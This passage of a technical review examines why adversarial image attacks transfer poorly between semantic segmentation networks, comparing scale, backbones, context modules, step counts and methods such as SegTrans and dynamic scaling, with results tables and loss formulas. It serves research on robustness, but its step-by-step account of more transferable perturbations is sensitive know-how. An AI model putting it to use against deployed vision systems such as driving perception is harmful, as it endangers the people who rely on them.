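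| Target | Iterative, targeted | Iterative, untargeted | Single-step, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLab v2, VGG | 86.3 → 80.9 | 86.3 → 81.2 | 66.9 → 66.5 |
| FCN8, VGG | 84.9 → 78.5 | 86.0 → 82.0 | 65.8 → 65.4 |
| FCN8, ResNet | 80.3 → 74.1 | – | 63.5 → 63.1 |

Adding the other sizes made the targeted iterative attack more effective on all three targets, but only by five or six points. FCN8 with a VGG backbone still kept 78.5% of its score. The same attack computed directly on that network leaves it with 15.2%, so the added sizes closed only about a tenth of the gap between the transfer and white-box attacks. They closed a similar share of the gap for FCN8 with a ResNet backbone, whose white-box figure is 26.4%.

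The surrogate branch and all three targets processed full-size images, yet the perturbation made at full size still left each target with at least 80% of its score. A mismatch in image size can't have caused that poor transfer. Arnab and colleagues present the better transfer of full-size and multiscale perturbations as support for their hypothesis. It does support the claim that the wrong size weakens transfer further, since perturbations made at half size left these targets with 98% or more of their scores, but it doesn't show that the right size is enough for the attack to transfer well.

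Single-step attacks transfer better than iterative ones. FGSM at full size left the surrogate branch with 37.7%, so it did less damage there than the iterative attack, but it left FCN8 with a VGG backbone at 65.8%, compared with 84.9% for the iterative attack. Kurakin and colleagues had found the same trade-off in classifiers. Part of the advantage may be that the single-step perturbation is larger. FGSM changes almost every colour value by the full 8. Ten steps of size 1 reach that limit only where nearly all the steps go in the same direction, so the iterative attack leaves much of the allowed change unused. Including the other sizes improved single-step transfer by only 0.4 points on each target, so scale contributes almost nothing to these results.

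These iterative attacks also transferred unusually badly by later standards. In 2021, Gu and colleagues ran a plain attack on a DeepLabv3 with a ResNet50 backbone, and the resulting images reduced an FCN-8s with a VGG backbone to about 38% of its clean score on Pascal VOC. They used images of a fixed size and nearly the same perturbation budget, but their steps were about two and a half times as large. Their networks and number of steps also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of step size. But it suggests that some of the failure in the table comes from the attack settings rather than scale or architecture.

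These results don't rule out a broader version of the scale hypothesis. Two networks that receive the same full-size image can still differ in the scale at which they recognise objects, because their dilated convolutions and pooling layers cover areas of different sizes. Three fixed sizes, none larger than the original, may not account for that difference. Gu and colleagues favour this explanation, and their dynamic scaling, which resizes the image by a new random factor at every step, improved transfer between architectures far more than the three fixed sizes did here. If the mismatch comes from the convolution and pooling layers, swapping them while keeping the backbone fixed should change how well an attack transfers.

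## Do dilated convolutions and context modules block transfer, or does the backbone?

Differences between backbones are mostly what block transfer. When two networks share a backbone, an attack computed on one usually ruins the other's predictions too, even if they gather context in quite different ways. A matching context module hardly helps an attack transfer between different backbones. But the networks that share a backbone in these tests probably also started from the same pre-trained weights, so it isn't clear whether the shared design or the shared weights let the attack transfer.

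Differences between context modules could plausibly block transfer. PSPNet's module averages features over whole regions, while DeepLabv3's mostly combines features from widely spaced points, so a perturbation that exploits one of these patterns may have no effect through the other. Gu and colleagues and Song and colleagues both attribute part of the weak transfer to differences of this kind.

### Changing one part at a time

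Some of the networks that Gu and colleagues tested differ in only one part, so their results allow a direct comparison of the context module and the backbone. On Pascal VOC, they computed a plain attack on a PSPNet with a ResNet50 backbone, which retained 6% of its clean mIoU. The same adversarial images reduced the mIoU of DeepLabv3 with ResNet50, which differs only in the context module, from 78.17% to 6.57%, about 8% of its clean value. They reduced the mIoU of PSPNet with ResNet101, which differs only in the backbone, from 79.11% to 37.06%, about 47% of its clean value.

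Changing both the context module and the backbone, to DeepLabv3 with ResNet101, left 48%. Once the backbone had changed, changing the module as well made a difference of less than two percentage points.

The same pattern appears in *TranSegPGD*, where Jia, Gu and colleagues (2023) introduced an attack with a modified loss and used plain PGD as a baseline. They also computed attacks on the ResNet101 networks. The table gives the retained mIoU, in percent, under plain PGD on Pascal VOC.

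| Surrogate | PSPNet, ResNet50 | DeepLabv3, ResNet50 | PSPNet, ResNet101 | DeepLabv3, ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, ResNet50 | 6 (white-box) | 6 | 47 | 48 |
| DeepLabv3, ResNet50 | 5 | 5 (white-box) | 41 | 42 |
| PSPNet, ResNet101 | 40 | 40 | 4 (white-box) | 7 |
| DeepLabv3, ResNet101 | 40 | 39 | 6 | 4 (white-box) |

The target kept at most 7% when the backbone stayed the same and at least 39% when it changed. In one case, PSPNet with ResNet50 scored lower under the attack transferred from DeepLabv3 (4.04% mIoU) than under its own white-box attack (4.60%).

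This confirmation is less independent than it looks, because both papers almost certainly used the same trained networks. All four clean scores match those of Gu and colleagues to two decimal places, and Jindong Gu is an author of both papers. Jia and colleagues do show that the pattern also holds in the opposite direction and with different attack settings (20 steps, where Gu and colleagues report the result after five).

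Song and colleagues provide a larger check with networks of their own. They combined four segmentation designs (FCN, PSPNet, DeepLabv1 and DeepLabv3+) with three backbones (MobileNet, ResNet50 and ResNet101) and tested their own attack, SegTrans, between all twelve networks. Converting their Pascal VOC results to retained mIoU and averaging by type of pair gives:

| Surrogate and target | Number of pairs | Mean retained mIoU | Range |
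|---|---|---|---|
| Same network (white-box) | 12 | 5% | 1–13% |
| Same backbone, different design | 36 | 8% | 1–21% |
| Same design, different backbone | 24 | 31% | 11–67% |
| Both different | 72 | 33% | 12–59% |

Changing the design weakens the attack by about two points, whether or not the backbone changes too. Changing the backbone weakens it by about 25. Targets with a different backbone kept less of their score here than under PGD in the previous table, probably because SegTrans transfers better than PGD. In both tables, changing the backbone matters far more than changing the design.

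A mismatch in context modules is therefore a poor explanation of weak transfer between these networks, although the modules can still affect how good a surrogate is. In tests by Gu and colleagues, the attack from DeepLabv3 with ResNet50 left PSPNet with ResNet101 at 28%, while the attack from PSPNet with ResNet50 left it at 47%. DeepLabv3 was the better surrogate even though its context module differs from the target's.

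A rough argument shows why the backbone would matter so much. Write $g$ for the backbone and $h$ for the layers on top of it, so that the network's output is $h(g(x))$. By the chain rule, the gradient that the attacker follows is

$$\nabla_x L=J_g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_{g(x)}L,$$

where the matrix $J_g(x)$ records how each feature responds to a small change in each pixel value. If two networks have nearly the same $g$, they have nearly the same $J_g$, and the image changes that move one network's features will move the other's. The context module only receives those features. Once the attack has badly distorted them, it may not matter much whether the next layer pools them or runs dilated convolutions over them. Neither Gu and colleagues nor Jia and colleagues measured the features, so this remains an explanation and not a finding.

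### Shared design or shared weights?

Like the FCN copies in the DAG experiments, PSPNet and DeepLabv3 with ResNet50 may have started with identical backbones, taken from one classifier trained on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs). If so, their backbones differ only because of later training on segmentation, and it is much less surprising that the attack transfers between them. Neither Gu and colleagues nor Jia and colleagues states which weights they started from.

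ResNet50 and ResNet101 can't start from the same full set of weights because they have different numbers of layers, so every test that swaps one for the other changes both the design and the starting weights.

Differences in weights probably hinder transfer more than differences in design. ResNet101 only adds more of the same kinds of blocks to ResNet50, yet switching the target to it raised the retained share from 8% to 47%. An FCN with a VGG backbone and no context module is much less similar to PSPNet with ResNet101, but it was almost as good a surrogate, leaving that target at 51%. On Cityscapes the FCN was slightly better, at 36% compared with 38% for PSPNet with ResNet50. Gu and colleagues gave the FCN 1,000 attack steps and the ResNet networks five, reporting the best result for each. If similar design mattered most, the ResNet50 surrogate should have had a clear advantage against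 the ResNet101 target. Xiao and colleagues also saw little transfer of targeted attacks between differently initialised copies of one dilated network, which fits this explanation.

Training two ResNet50 classifiers on ImageNet from different random weights, building a PSPNet on each, and attacking one with adversarial examples made on the other would settle this. A retained share near 8% would point to the design, and one near 47% to the weights. The answer matters to a defender because retraining a backbone from scratch is much easier than inventing a new one.

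One older result doesn't fit the pattern and shows that a shared type of backbone doesn't guarantee good transfer. When Arnab and colleagues computed their targeted iterative attack on DeepLab v2 with a ResNet101 backbone, FCN8 with ResNet101 kept only six points less of its score than DeepLab v2 with VGG. The attack settings may be part of the explanation. The two ResNet101 backbones may also have started from different weights, or moved further apart in training, since Arnab and colleagues extended the Pascal VOC training set to about 70,000 images.

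More recent evidence from a related task also suggests that sharing a backbone has a smaller effect. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) covers networks that compare two aerial or satellite images of the same place and label what changed. The researchers ran PGD on six of these networks with a budget of only 2, and measured success as the relative fall in F-score, which combines the share of detected changes that are real with the share of real changes detected. White-box attacks reduced the score by 88% on average, and transferred attacks reduced it by 4%. Attacks transferred best between the two networks that shared a backbone, a transformer called PVTv2-B2, and reduced the score by 13% in one direction and 27% in the other. The researchers describe this as an association within their set of models, because they didn't measure whether the features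 or gradients were similar. Even the larger reduction is modest, so a shared backbone helps transfer only a little when the budget is small.

Patch attacks, which put a visible pattern in part of the scene, show a similar tendency. In *SwitchPatch* (2025), patches succeeded 47% to 60% of the time when transferred between SegFormer and SETR, whose transformer backbones are related but not identical. The success rate was 19% to 39% between either of these models and DeepLabv3.

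### What context modules and dilated convolutions do change

Context modules affect how a network responds to attacks computed on it. Arnab and colleagues tested Dilated-Net, which has a VGG-based front end and a separate context module, with and without the module. On Cityscapes, adding the module made the network slightly less robust at every perturbation budget, under both single-step and iterative attacks. The same held for most budgets on Pascal VOC. The module made the network less robust even though it improves accuracy on clean images.

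These were white-box attacks with a new perturbation for each version, so they don't test whether a perturbation made without the module would work on the network that has it. They are evidence against the simplest form of the idea that context protects a network by letting it correct damaged regions, because adding the module should then have helped.

There is even less evidence on dilated convolutions alone. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2019) comes closest to testing their effect. It replaced the dilated convolutions in the backbone of DeepLabv3+ with ordinary ones, retrained the network and compared the two versions. It also retrained versions with the module of parallel dilated convolutions removed or replaced by a different one. But it tested them all on image corruptions, not attacks. The comparison of PSPNet with DeepLabv3 can't show whether dilation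 in the backbone limits transfer, because both use a dilated ResNet. Testing whether attacks transfer between the retrained versions of DeepLabv3+ would be a good way to find out, as long as they all started from the same weights.

The clearest demonstration that attacks can act through context comes from Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*. Their attacker may perturb only one part of the image and tries to change the labels in another, for instance altering the road so that the network mislabels the cars. A perturbation mask $M$ is 1 where the attacker may change the image and 0 elsewhere. A fooling mask $F$ is 1 where the labels should change. The attack is indirect when the masks don't overlap. With $y_j$ for the network's label at pixel $j$ of the clean image $X$, and $J$ for the cross-entropy, the untargeted version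 looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

$$-\sum_{j:\,F_j=1}J\big(y_j,f(X+M\odot\delta)_j\big)+\sum_{j:\,F_j=0}J\big(y_j,f(X+M\odot\delta)_j\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Lowering the first term makes the network abandon its labels in the chosen region, and lowering the second keeps its labels everywhere else.

Nakka and Salzmann compared an FCN with PSPNet and with two networks, PSANet and DANet, that use attention to combine features from distant positions. All four had the same ResNet backbone. Their targeted attacks on Cityscapes perturbed a few patches of static background to make the networks label vehicles as the nearest background class. The attacks hardly affected the FCN but changed the labels of distant vehicles in the other three. These networks were vulnerable even when the perturbed region covered less than 1% of the image. Nakka and Salzmann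 argue that a network that uses distant pixels to improve its labels also allows changes in those pixels to make the labels wrong.

So context modules matter a great deal for this indirect attack and very little for transfer of ordinary PGD. These results are compatible because PGD may change every pixel, including the car's own, and can therefore distort the backbone's features at the car directly, whereas an indirect attack must act through distant context. If Nakka and Salzmann's explanation is right, indirect perturbations should transfer badly between a PSPNet and a DeepLabv3 even with the same backbone. Their experiments don't test this, because they computed each perturbation on the network they were attacking.

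### SegTrans

Song and colleagues designed SegTrans to address two proposed causes of weak transfer. The first, which they call "tight coupling," is that a segmentation network uses one object to label another, as with a motorcycle and its rider. The second, "feature fixation," is that a perturbation depends too heavily on its surrogate's features.

As evidence of feature fixation, Song and colleagues offer heat maps made with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to estimate which regions of an image contributed most to a network's output. The maps for FCN, PSPNet, DeepLabv1 and DeepLabv3+ highlight different regions of the same image. Song and colleagues attribute this to differences in receptive field (the area of the image that can affect one output), context modelling and attention. Their transfer results don't support that part of the explanation. When these designs shared a backbone, adversarial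 examples made on one cut the others' scores to only 8% of their original values. Perturbations may well be tied to a surrogate's features, but the features that matter seem to come mostly from the backbone.

To test tight coupling, they removed the background around the objects in each image and ran the attack again. On both datasets, the attack was clearly more successful without the background at every number of steps they plotted. Tight coupling predicts this result, but other explanations could also account for it. An object on a blank background is an unfamiliar input, and a network that is already unsure of its labels should be easier to fool. Removing the background also changes which pixels and classes the network can get wrong. It might make white-box attacks more effective too. The test would then show that context makes networks more robust in general, but it wouldn't explain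 the gap between surrogate and target.

The attack itself is simple. It hides most of the image from the surrogate at each step, so that the perturbation can't rely on the whole scene. With the default settings, each of the ten steps works as follows:

1. Divide the image into a grid of 16 equal cells.
2. Choose a random square, 32 pixels on a side, in each cell. Keep those squares and set the rest of the image to black.
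3. Repeat this with new squares until there are five masked copies.
4. Run the surrogate on the copies and change the perturbation to increase its errors, within a budget of 8.

With $m_j$ for the mask that makes copy $j$, equal to 1 inside the squares and 0 outside, the attack minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}=-\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathrm{CE}\big(f((x+\delta)\odot m_j),\,y\big),$$

where $T$ is the number of copies. Because of the minus sign, lowering this value raises the cross-entropy. The masks also control where the image changes: multiplying a pixel by zero removes its gradient, so each copy can alter the perturbation only inside its own squares. On a 512×512 image, the squares cover about 6% of the pixels. As written, the loss still uses the complete label map $y$, so it also counts errors on pixels that the surrogate sees as black.

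Song and colleagues varied these settings one at a time. The attack worked about equally well with any grid of four or more cells, and best with 16. Squares of 32 pixels worked better than smaller or larger ones, and using more than five copies made little difference. The decline with larger squares fits their account, since larger squares preserve more of the scene. As a control, they computed a perturbation from an entirely black image, which lowered mIoU by only 2.76 points, about as much as random noise, so the black areas alone don't produce a useful perturbation.

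They compared SegTrans with eight other attacks. The next table gives the main results as retained mIoU, averaged over three surrogates for each target. MI-FGSM adds momentum to the iterative attack, so each step also follows the direction of earlier ones. Dynamic scaling is the random resizing introduced by Gu and colleagues, and Advanced-FGSM weights the pixels by the network's uncertainty. EBAD, from *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, uses several surrogates at once. The last column gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when the attacked image matches the original more closely.

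| Attack | DeepLabv3+, Pascal VOC | DeepLabv3+, Cityscapes | PSPNet, Pascal VOC | PSPNet, Cityscapes | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 50% | 34% | 70% | 70% | 37.8 dB |
| MI-FGSM | 34% | 22% | 52% | 46% | 32.2 dB |
| Dynamic scaling | 47% | 24% | 57% | 52% | 38.0 dB |
| Advanced-FGSM | 47% | 18% | 51% | 43% | 32.0 dB |
| EBAD | 37% | 19% | 53% | 36% | 37.8 dB |
| SegTrans | 20% | 12% | 44% | 18% | 30.6 dB |

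The other three attacks, including TranSegPGD, change how the loss weights the pixels. They improved on PGD by at most nine points. SegTrans lowered scores the most in all four columns, and on Cityscapes PSPNet scored half as much under SegTrans as under EBAD.

SegTrans also changed the images much more than PGD did. For 8-bit images, PSNR is $20\log_{10}(255/r)$, where $r$ is the root-mean-square change per colour value. PGD's 37.8 dB means a typical change of about 3.3, and SegTrans's 30.6 dB means about 7.5. Changing every value by the full 8 would give 30.1 dB, so SegTrans uses nearly the whole budget and PGD less than half of it. SegTrans's PSNR is about 6 dB below the 36.4 dB average that Song and colleagues cite, which makes its perturbation about twice as large as one at that average, though they call its image quality slightly lower than average.

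Some of SegTrans's advantage over PGD must come from its larger perturbations, since MI-FGSM and Advanced-FGSM also produce large perturbations and also beat PGD everywhere. But size doesn't explain all of it. On Pascal VOC, SegTrans reduces DeepLabv3+ to 20%, while MI-FGSM reduces it to 34% with a perturbation only about a fifth smaller. EBAD also does well with perturbations no larger than PGD's. A fair test of the masking idea would increase PGD's step size until its images were as distorted as SegTrans's.

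Several of the published figures also need careful reading. Song and colleagues claim a success rate above 50% for all 288 combinations of surrogate, target and dataset, where the success rate is the drop in mIoU in points. But their own results exceed 50 in only 160 combinations, and the lowest is 24.95. The threshold was also a strange choice, because a target that scores 53% on clean images can lose at most 53 points.

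The Pascal VOC results for dynamic scaling and Advanced-FGSM against DeepLabv3+ are identical to the second decimal for all three surrogates (40.13, 40.10 and 39.45). The two attacks distort the images by very different amounts and give different results in every other column, so at least one set is probably a copying error. Those numbers are therefore not reliable evidence that dynamic scaling barely helps on Pascal VOC.

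Song and colleagues' claim that SegTrans runs within 6% of PGD's speed is also wrong. On Pascal VOC, they report 1.93 images per second for SegTrans and 2.36 for PGD, which makes SegTrans 18% slower. On Cityscapes it is 23% slower. Even those gaps are surprisingly small for an attack that runs the surrogate on five masked copies at every step.

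## Does the attack overfit to the surrogate's per-pixel loss?

Some attacks overfit, but overfitting can't be the main reason attacks transfer poorly between segmentation networks. Gu and colleagues found that too many attack steps made transfer worse when the surrogate had a ResNet backbone. Extra steps never made transfer worse when the surrogate was an FCN built on VGG, yet those attacks still left the ResNet-based targets with 28% to 51% of their scores.

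### The attack as a training run

*Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019) explains how an attack can overfit in the same way as a trained network. The surrogate is like the training set, the pixel values are like the parameters, and the target networks are like the test set. An attacker with one surrogate has a training set of one, so the perturbation can easily depend on that network's peculiarities. Lin and colleagues conclude that methods that help trained networks generalise should also help attacks transfer. Their examples include using momentum and attacking several networks at once.

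An attack overfits to its surrogate when more steps keep lowering the surrogate's mIoU but the target's mIoU starts to recover, just as a network overfits when its training error keeps falling but its test error starts to rise. A larger drop in mIoU on the surrogate than on the target is not enough to show overfitting, because even a network whose training stopped at the ideal moment usually does somewhat worse on new data than on its training data.

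Song and colleagues use the word more broadly when they describe feature fixation as overfitting to the surrogate's features. Used this way, "the attack overfits" means little more than "the attack transfers poorly". The narrower claim, that the attack overfits to the surrogate's per-pixel loss, is easier to test because it predicts what happens to the target as the number of steps grows.

### What more steps do

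Gu and colleagues let each colour value change by up to 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 7.7 on a scale of 0 to 255. Each step changed a value by 0.01, so three steps in the same direction reached the limit. During the first three steps, transfer can improve simply because the perturbation is growing.

The first experiments used ImageNet classifiers. The targets were still fairly accurate after two attack steps. Their accuracy was lowest after roughly 10 to 20 steps and had risen again by 100. This happened with every surrogate tested, most sharply with ResNet and least with VGG. GoogLeNet, which has parallel paths but no skip connections, fell in between.

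The segmentation networks behaved differently. With a PSPNet on ResNet50 as the surrogate, transfer began to worsen after only about five steps. A PSPNet on ResNet101 and a DeepLabv3 on ResNet50 gave similar results. But with FCN-8s on VGG16, transfer didn't worsen even after 10,000 steps.

Gu and colleagues find this interesting because the VGG backbone has far more parameters than the ResNet one. In training, a larger network can usually overfit more. But the attack adjusts the image's pixels rather than the surrogate's weights, and the pixels are the same whichever surrogate supplies the gradient, so there was little reason to expect the larger backbone to cause more overfitting.

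Other work on classifiers only partly confirms the classifier curves. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) reports that the plain iterative attack transferred worse as the number of steps rose from 1 to 10, whereas Gu and colleagues mostly saw improvement over that range. The step size may explain the difference. The usual version of this attack takes smaller steps when it takes more of them, so, as in the experiments by Arnab and colleagues, the longer attacks may have transferred worse partly because they used less of the budget.

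A recent measurement shows very little overfitting. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, ran PGD on a ResNet50 classifier and tested the resulting adversarial examples on ten other classifiers. The average success rate was 13.4% after 10 steps, 14.1% after 20 and 13.7% after 40. Between 20 and 40 steps, the rate fell on nine of the ten targets, each time by less than one percentage point. It may fall more steeply after 40 steps, since Gu and colleagues ran their attacks for longer.

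Attacks designed for transfer often benefit from more steps. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) found that many such attacks without momentum did best at about 50 steps and then levelled off. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, also found that most attacks improved with more steps, but noted that an attacker can't know the best stopping point in advance. Gu and colleagues chose five steps for their ResNet surrogates by looking at the targets, which is like using the test set to decide when to stop training. A real attacker would need a second network of their own as a validation set.

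For segmentation, He and colleagues partly test for this overfitting by comparing one-step FGSM with ten-step PGD. The table gives the target's retained mIoU on Pascal VOC.

| Surrogate | Target | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3, ResNet50 | FCN, VGG16 | 71% | 87% |
| DeepLabv3+, ResNet101 | FCN, VGG16 | 73% | 87% |
| DeepLabv3, ResNet50 | DeepLabv3+, ResNet101 | 66% | 54% |
| DeepLabv3+, ResNet101 | DeepLabv3, ResNet50 | 66% | 47% |
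| FCN, VGG16 | DeepLabv3, ResNet50 | 51% | 26% |
| FCN, VGG16 | DeepLabv3+, ResNet101 | 60% | 38% |

More steps helped the VGG surrogate against both targets. They helped the ResNet surrogates against each other but hurt them against VGG. On Cityscapes, more steps also hurt transfer between ResNet and MobileNetV2, another backbone with skip connections. An attack from ResNet101 left the MobileNetV2 version with 36% after one step and 53% after ten.

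These results broadly fit those of Gu and colleagues, but the ten-step perturbations were smaller than the one-step ones. Judging by the image-quality scores, they were about a third as large when made with the ResNet surrogates and about half as large when made with the FCN. This difference could account for much of the lost transfer to VGG. It can't explain the whole pattern, because the same ten-step images that did less damage to the FCN did more damage to the other ResNet.

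### Skip connections and residual branches

Gu and colleagues attribute the overfitting to ResNet's building blocks. Each block has a skip connection, which carries the input $z_i$ past the block, and a residual branch, which computes a correction $f_{i+1}(z_i)$ to that input. They blame the residual branches rather than the skip connections. They argue that as the attack goes on, it increasingly exploits what the residual branches have learned, and other networks have learned something different.

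They cite Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, who tested the two paths separately on classifiers. Wu and colleagues' attack, the Skip Gradient Method, computes the gradient of the loss $\ell$ for a network with $L$ blocks as

$$\nabla_x \ell=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_L}\prod_{i=0}^{L-1}\left(1+\gamma\,\frac{\partial f_{i+1}}{\partial z_i}\right)\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial x}.$$

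In each factor, the 1 comes from the skip connection and the other term from the residual branch. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives the ordinary gradient, and a smaller $\gamma$ reduces the contribution of the residual branches. The reduction multiplies with each branch, so at $\gamma=0.5$ a route through ten residual branches has about a thousandth of its normal weight.

Reducing this contribution improved transfer. With a ResNet152 surrogate, a VGG19 target and ten steps, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% at $\gamma=0.2$, while success on the surrogate stayed at 99.9%. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024) extends the method to other kinds of skip connection. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, concludes that changing how the gradient passes through the surrogate consistently improves transfer.

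So gradients through residual branches do transfer worse, at least between classifiers. But Wu and colleagues didn't publish a curve over many steps, so their results don't show that these gradients make transfer worse as the number of steps grows. Their one-step results allow a rough check. With ResNet152 as the surrogate, Inception v3 as the target and $\gamma=0.5$, the method raised the success rate by 4 points for a one-step attack and by 18 points for a ten-step attack. The residual branches seem to harm transfer more in longer attacks, which fits Gu and colleagues' explanation. Part of the difference may be because the one-step attack is weaker in general, since it fooled even the surrogate on only 72% of images.

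The comparison with VGG is harder to explain. VGG has no skip connections, so its whole gradient passes through learned convolutions. If learned layers always made attacks overfit to the surrogate, attacks on VGG should overfit at least as much as attacks on ResNet. Gu and colleagues' explanation therefore requires residual branches to learn something unusually specific to their own network. That is plausible, since a residual branch only has to learn what to add to its input, but Gu and colleagues didn't compare what the layers had learned.

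He and colleagues also tried IAA, an attack on segmentation networks that gives the residual connections adjustable weights and replaces the network's activation function with a smoother one. When the attacks were made on the two ResNet surrogates, the VGG-based FCN kept 86% and 87% of its score under IAA, and 87% in both cases under plain PGD. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because IAA changes two things at once and doesn't choose the weights specifically to reduce the contribution of the residual branches.

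The comparison between FCN-8s and PSPNet also cannot isolate the effect of skip connections. PSPNet differs in having a deeper backbone, dilated convolutions and a pooling module, and it scores about nine points higher on clean Pascal VOC images. FCN-8s also has skip connections of its own, since it adds predictions from earlier layers to the final one. ResNet still overfitted more than VGG in the classifier experiments, which remove some of these differences. But Gu and colleagues did not test a plain FCN on ResNet or a PSPNet on VGG as a surrogate.

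### Averaging over pixels

An attack overfits to a ResNet-based segmentation network after about 5 steps, but takes more than 20 to overfit to a ResNet classifier. Both networks have residual branches, so these can't explain the difference. Gu and colleagues suggest that the loss is responsible. They assume that, because the segmentation loss averages over all pixels, its gradient matches the surrogate more accurately and the attack therefore overfits sooner. They ran no experiment to test this.

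The attack could plausibly overfit to the surrogate's per-pixel loss. In training, a gradient computed from a few examples is noisy, and the noise can keep a network from fitting its data too closely. Averaging the attack's gradient over hundreds of thousands of pixels might remove similar noise that would otherwise keep the attack from fitting the surrogate too closely.

A simple model shows what is missing from this argument. Suppose that the gradient from pixel $i$ is

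$$g_i=s+m+e_i,$$

where $s$ is a direction that also works on other networks, $m$ is a direction that works only on the surrogate, and $e_i$ is noise that differs from pixel to pixel. Averaging over $n$ pixels shrinks the variance of the noise by a factor of $n$ if the noise is independent, but leaves $s+m$ unchanged. The average therefore gives a more accurate estimate of the transferable direction as well as the surrogate-specific one. For averaging to cause overfitting, the noise would have to hold back $m$ more than $s$, and nobody has shown that it does.

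The FCN result also counts against this explanation. Gu and colleagues attacked FCN-8s using the same averaged loss. The attack fitted that surrogate very closely, leaving it with 1% of its original score after 1,000 steps, but transfer didn't get worse. Averaging over pixels is therefore not enough to cause overfitting.

Averaging could still speed up overfitting in networks that are already prone to it, which is closer to what Gu and colleagues propose. But even this explanation is incomplete, because it doesn't account for the opposite effects they found with two backbones. Overfitting occurred with VGG classifiers but disappeared when VGG became the backbone of a segmentation network. With ResNet, the same change of task made overfitting start sooner.

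Gu and colleagues' dynamic scaling also keeps the averaged loss, yet with it they saw no overfitting even on ResNet surrogates.

### How much of the gap does overfitting explain?

Stopping at the best step removes any loss of transfer caused by running the attack too long. Attacks made with the FCN-8s surrogate had no such loss, but they were still much less effective on other networks. The next table converts Gu and colleagues' results after 1,000 steps to retained mIoU.

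| Network tested | Pascal VOC | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| FCN-8s, VGG16 (white-box) | 1% | 0.4% |
| PSPNet, ResNet50 | 38% | 28% |
| DeepLabv3, ResNet50 | 41% | 34% |
| PSPNet, ResNet101 | 51% | 36% |
| DeepLabv3, ResNet101 | 51% | 36% |

The ResNet surrogates show the same thing. The attack from PSPNet with a ResNet50 backbone transferred best after five steps, but even then FCN-8s kept 64% of its Pascal VOC score. Something other than excess steps must therefore account for most of the poor transfer.

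Comparing Gu and colleagues' 5-step results with Jia and colleagues' 20-step results gives a rough estimate of how much the extra steps reduce transfer to PSPNet on ResNet101, if the other attack settings were similar. With DeepLabv3 on ResNet50 as the surrogate, the target kept 28% after 5 steps and 41% after 20, so transfer fell by 13 points. With PSPNet on ResNet50 as the surrogate, the extra steps did not reduce transfer. DeepLabv3 itself kept 5% under the 20-step attack, 36 points less than the target, so even in the worse case overfitting explains only about a third of the gap between surrogate and target.

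### Separating the explanations

A first test, which requires no retraining, would be to apply the Skip Gradient Method to an existing PSPNet on ResNet50 and record the targets' mIoU at every step. If the residual branches cause the overfitting, lowering $\gamma$ should delay the step at which transfer starts to worsen, or prevent the worsening entirely.

The full experiment would vary the backbone and the loss independently. It would use two segmentation networks with the same moderately deep backbone, identical except that only one has skip connections. At each step, the attacker would compute the loss from a random sample of pixels, with sample sizes ranging from a few dozen pixels to the whole image. Samples of every size give the same gradient on average, but smaller ones give a noisier gradient. If averaging the loss over many pixels causes the overfitting, small samples should delay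 it in both networks. If overfitting requires both averaging and skip connections, only the network with skip connections should overfit, and it should do so sooner with larger samples.

Computing the loss on a small sample of pixels may give no gradient in parts of the image far from them, so those parts would stay unchanged and the overall perturbation would be smaller. The experimenter should compare perturbations of equal size, because otherwise a weaker attack could be mistaken for delayed overfitting.

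No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run either test on segmentation networks. Song and colleagues' SegTrans is related to the averaging question, but it masks the image rather than the loss.

Liu and colleagues test a related idea, that a perturbation fits the surrogate's exact weights too closely. Their attack first searches for a good starting perturbation, using a second network to judge the result, and during the search it also adjusts the surrogate's weights to resist the attack. With a DeepLabv3 on ResNet50 as the surrogate on Cityscapes, a momentum attack left DeepLabv3 on ResNet101 with 12% of its score. The learned starting perturbation reduced this to 5%, and adjusting the weights as well raised it to 6%. The adjustment made transfer slightly worse to all seven other convolutional networks and slightly better to the two transformers. The exact weights therefore don't seem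 to matter much for transfer between convolutional networks, although the adjustments may have been too small to show an effect. Most of the improvement came from the learned starting perturbation, and so perhaps from the second network used to choose it.

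## Do random resizing and other input transformations restore transfer?

Random resizing restores much of the lost transfer between convolutional networks, as long as the attacker resizes the label map along with the image. Gu and colleagues tested twelve pairs of networks with different backbones on Pascal VOC. An attack at one fixed size left the targets with 28% to 64% of their clean scores, while their random resizing method, dynamic scaling, left them with 12% to 29%. The reason this works is less clear. Gu and colleagues designed the method for networks that recognise objects at different scales, but transformations that don't change scale also seem to help.

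### One step of dynamic scaling

Dynamic scaling is ordinary PGD with a random resize before each gradient. The attacker chooses a number $\lambda$ that sets how far the size may vary. For an image of 512×512 pixels and $\lambda=0.5$, one step works as follows:

1. Draw a factor at random, with equal chances, between $1-\lambda$ and $1+\lambda$, so between 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose it is 0.75.
2. Make a copy of the current image at 384×384 pixels, and a copy of the label map at the same size.
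3. Run the surrogate on the small image and average the cross-entropy over its 147,456 pixels.
4. Carry the gradient back through the resizing, which gives a direction for each of the 786,432 colour values in the full-size image.
5. Move each value one step in that direction, then clip it to the perturbation budget.

With $\psi$ for the resizing drawn at this step, and $H'$ and $W'$ for the new height and width, the loss is

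$$L=\frac{1}{H'\times W'}\sum_{i=1}^{H'\times W'}\mathrm{CE}\big(f(\psi(x))_i,\,\psi(Y)_i\big).$$

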